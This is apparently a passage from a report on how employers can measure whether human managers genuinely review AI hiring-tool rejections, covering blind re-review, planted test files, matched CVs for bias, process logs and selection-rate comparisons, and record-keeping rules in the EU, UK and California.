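To estimate d and f, an employer can ask another manager to decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the colour, the score or the original decision. The employer counts a rejection as an error if the second manager would have reversed it, then checks how many of these errors the first manager caught. An expert in a lawsuit can do the same with old cases if the employer kept the files.

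A simple random sample gives an imprecise estimate of d, the share of wrong rejections that the first manager caught. Reading 200 of the 600 files at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours and turn up about 20 wrong rejections, of which the first manager had caught about four. The estimate of d would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 42%.

The second manager could get a better estimate in the same 17 hours by reading all 23 files that the first manager reversed and a random 177 of the others, with all 200 mixed together. She would find the 12 good reversals and about 15 missed errors, and the interval for d would narrow to roughly 13% to 29%.

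These calculations assume the second manager makes no mistakes. If she found all 60 errors but also wanted to advance 5% of the 540 people the tool had correctly rejected, the employer would count 87 errors. The first manager's apparent catch rate would fall from 20% to about 14%, even though the first manager's decisions had not changed. Having two blind readers assess each file and discuss their disagreements would help, but it would double the cost.

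Blind decisions can also show how much the colour influenced the manager. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accept advice by comparing them with a control group that never saw it. Suppose managers who see the colours rescue 20% of the wrongly rejected candidates, while comparable managers who don't see them rescue 60%. The red label lowered the rescue rate by 40 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the managers who saw it accepted about two-thirds of the bad advice they would otherwise have rejected. A low catch rate alone would not show this, because the managers might have been poor judges of CVs.

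### Errors planted in the queue

An employer can avoid some disputes about who was right by adding files whose correct outcome it already knows. If a manager reverses 8 of 40 strong applications that the employer deliberately marked red, her catch rate for files like these is about 20%. Weak applications marked red provide an estimate of f. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

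A software fault created a test of this kind at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how staff there decided which calls to investigate using a tool that scored risk from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" flag, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. For more than a year, the fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores.

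Staff followed 66% of the mandatory flags overall but only 57% of those that should not have appeared. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases the tool had underestimated, compared with around 30% of the others.

The result is encouraging because these were trained staff making real decisions, but they still followed more than half of the mistaken flags. They could also look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived, advantages that a hiring manager may lack. "Mistaken" means that the displayed score differed from a later recalculation, so the study did not measure how often staff judged a family's situation correctly.

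*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create hiring files with a known answer. The researchers write a CV that meets every requirement in a job advertisement, then remove some required qualifications or add some preferred ones. One candidate then has all the other's qualifications and more, so any sensible reviewer should prefer her. The researchers used these CVs to test language models, but an employer could mark the stronger one red and the weaker one green, then see whether the manager objects.

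Artificial test files can accidentally reveal the intended answer. Mohammadi and colleagues had a language model write 300 CVs at four levels of quality and found that it wrote longer ones for better candidates. The shortest CV in the top group had 5,263 characters and the longest in any other group had 5,243, so a reviewer could have identified every top candidate by length alone. When the researchers generated new CVs of similar length, counting how many of the publication venues named in the advertisement appeared in each CV separated the groups almost as well. They recommend sorting test files by a few crude features, such as length, before trusting them.

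A manager may also reverse a planted error by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, separately records "right-reason hits", where the overseer identifies what was wrong. An employer could ask managers for their reasons and not count reversals made for an unrelated one, such as the candidate's hobbies. Planted errors probably still overstate how many real errors a manager catches, because clear errors are easier to notice than arguable ones. Managers may also read more carefully if they know the queue contains tests.

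The test must not cause a real applicant to lose a job, so if an employer changes the colour on a genuine application, someone has to decide that application properly before any rejection goes out. Bad results could also become evidence in a lawsuit, although an employer whose lawyers commission the test may be able to withhold them, as Workday did with its bias tests.

### Applications that differ in one trait

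An employer can test a manager for bias, as well as a tool, by changing the name on a CV, or another sign of a protected trait, and marking both versions red. Castleman and colleagues reword the copies so that they are not identical. Different managers should see each version, since anyone who sees both may recognise the test.

Suppose an employer plants 200 pairs of CVs that all deserve an interview. Managers rescue 24 candidates called Emma (12%) and 12 called Fatima (6%). The test used earlier for the finance job gives z ≈ 2.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 pairs and the same percentages, z would be about 1.5 and the result inconclusive.

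The managers in this example also do their job badly, because they left 88% of the Emmas and 94% of the Fatimas wrongly rejected. A manager who rejected everyone would show no gap between the two groups. An employer therefore needs to estimate d as well as use matched applications, or it could mistake equal neglect for fair review.

### When nobody knows which rejections were wrong

A rejection is clearly wrong if the job requires a nursing licence and the tool missed the one on the applicant's CV, but it is much harder to tell whether the tool was wrong about her adaptability. An employer sees how well applicants work only if it hires them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the person who decided may have known things that aren't in the records.

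If 23 red candidates reach an interview and 12 do well, the employer learns that about half of the manager's reversals were good. But it learns nothing about the 48 suitable people she left in the pile, so it still can't calculate d.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, faced this problem with applications for professional jobs at a large US company. They knew whom the company hired, but only from among those it interviewed. They tried three ways around this:

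- They looked only at interviewed applicants and compared scores with hiring results.
- They estimated results for the others from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This works only if recruiters did not choose on the basis of something missing from the data.
- They compared strict and lenient screeners, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. The people whom strict screeners chose did no better than those whom lenient ones chose.

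An employer could use the third method on its own reviewers. Suppose it assigns red files to managers at random, and one manager reverses 2% of them while another reverses 8%. If the second manager's candidates do just as well at interview as the first's, the first manager is probably missing suitable people. However, Li and colleagues mostly measured whether the company hired someone, and interviewers may share the screeners' prejudices.

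The most direct solution is to interview a random sample of red candidates. With an error rate of 10%, an employer should find about six suitable people in 60 interviews. That is expensive for one vacancy but more reasonable for an employer that fills the same role hundreds of times a year. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) also mentions observing how rejected applicants perform at competing firms, though few employers could get that information.

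Under the EU and UK tests, a court looks at whether a person genuinely considered the case, and often does not need to know who would have been best at the job. A careful manager can consider a case and still be wrong, so a catch rate of 20% is poor evidence of rubber-stamping by itself. It is much stronger evidence if managers who cannot see the AI's recommendation catch 60% with the same files and the same amount of time.

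### Time logs, opened files and written reasons

Most disputes will start with ordinary process records, because employers can collect them automatically and nobody has to agree on which rejections were wrong. If a log shows 600 rejections in 50 minutes and no opened CVs, the employer will struggle to argue that its manager reviewed the rejections.

A suspiciously short review is harder to define. Li and colleagues cite a study of software engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At that pace, reviewing the red pile would take just over five hours. A manager who spends 30 seconds on a file may be reading it about as closely as recruiters read CVs without any tool, which is an argument against a fixed five-minute minimum.

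A manager can easily fake a long review by leaving a file open while she answers email, clicking on every document without reading it, or having a chatbot write 600 different reasons. Logs of opened files are evidence only that a reviewer had access to a warning sign, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes from being able to detect it.

An auditor can make it harder to fake a review by checking whether a manager's stated reasons mention facts found only in the CV, or by comparing her time log with the number of planted errors she caught. A manager who is recorded as spending six minutes on every file but misses all 40 planted errors is either not reading the files or unable to judge what she reads.

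Having the manager rate each file before she sees the score may reduce anchoring. It also creates a better record, because the employer gets a blind decision on every file instead of a sample. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the share of decisions with such a record as an indicator of effective oversight. But the manager could enter a careless rating to unlock the score, so the employer would still need to check some ratings against the files.

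### Selection rates before and after review

An employer can also compare the tool's selections with the final ones. In the example of 1,000 applications, the tool marked 105 of 600 men and 45 of 400 women green. Suppose all the green candidates go forward, none of the amber ones do, and the manager adds 23 red candidates.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
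| Before review | 105 (17.5%) | 45 (11.3%) | 0.64 |
| After a manager adds 7 men and 16 women | 112 (18.7%) | 61 (15.3%) | 0.82 |
| After a manager adds 18 men and 5 women | 123 (20.5%) | 50 (12.5%) | 0.61 |

Both managers have an override rate of 3.8%, but one narrows the disparity and the other widens it. The comparison does not show whether they chose suitable people, because the first manager could have reached 0.82 by picking 16 women at random. An employer should also compare the rates separately for each job, because pooling jobs can hide disparities that run in opposite directions.

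At Jobindex, the women's ratio rose from 0.710 among the tool's top picks to 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from its list. The recruiters therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap to equal rates (a ratio of 1).

This calculation requires data on gender, which Jobindex had stopped collecting from new jobseekers in 2021 to keep recruiters from using it. Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names. In tests on people whose gender they knew, the method assigned a gender to 94.5% of them, and about 99% of those assignments were correct. Employers can therefore hide a trait from reviewers and still measure its effect, though names are a much less reliable guide to disability or age.

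No published audit of a hiring process appears to have measured how many of a tool's errors its reviewers caught. The bias audits New York City requires examine the tool rather than its reviewers. The closest is Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's economic development agency, in *Applied and Filtered* (2026). It covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Analysts at the agency searched a vendor's platform for candidates, reviewed the results and sent shortlists to employers.

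Women made up similar shares of registered candidates (51.5%) and hires (49.8%) overall, but their share changed at the shortlist stage in some sectors. In real estate and architecture, they were 27.0% of matched candidates and 14.6% of the shortlist, which implies that women reached the shortlist at about 0.46 times the men's rate. In healthcare, women's share rose by 4.9 percentage points at the same stage.

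The analysts may have been responsible for the first figure, but the audit could not establish this. It had no data on candidates' qualifications, and the agency had not recorded which keywords its analysts searched for or why they excluded anyone. The platform also allowed filtering by sex and age, and nobody had logged whether analysts used those filters. Galdón-Clavell concluded that individual reviewers could not be analyzed without the keyword data.

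### What employers have to record

Existing rules would preserve some of this evidence, but they mostly concern the system's output.

| Rule | What the employer keeps or records | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system's logs, for at least six months | What the reviewer read and why she agreed |
| California's civil rights regulations | Selection criteria, outputs and audit findings, for four years | Time per file and the reviewer's own rating |
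| ICO drafts and audit toolkit, UK | How people took part, their overrides and what they considered | How many of the tool's errors they missed |

The UK documents come closest to requiring evidence of review, but they are only guidance. The toolkit advises employers to test the process on a sample of decisions and to have a way to reverse the work of "one rogue human reviewer". According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO also expects monthly bias reviews. None of the three rules in the table expressly calls for estimating d or f.

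In the EU, technical standards may eventually give more detail on how to test oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum write that standards for checking compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements are still under development.

An employer that has to prove its review was real, as Uber had to in Amsterdam, may struggle if it keeps only the minimum records. If a rejected applicant sued an EU employer after a year, six months of system logs would be little help. The employer might still have her score of 41, but no record of whether anyone had opened her CV.
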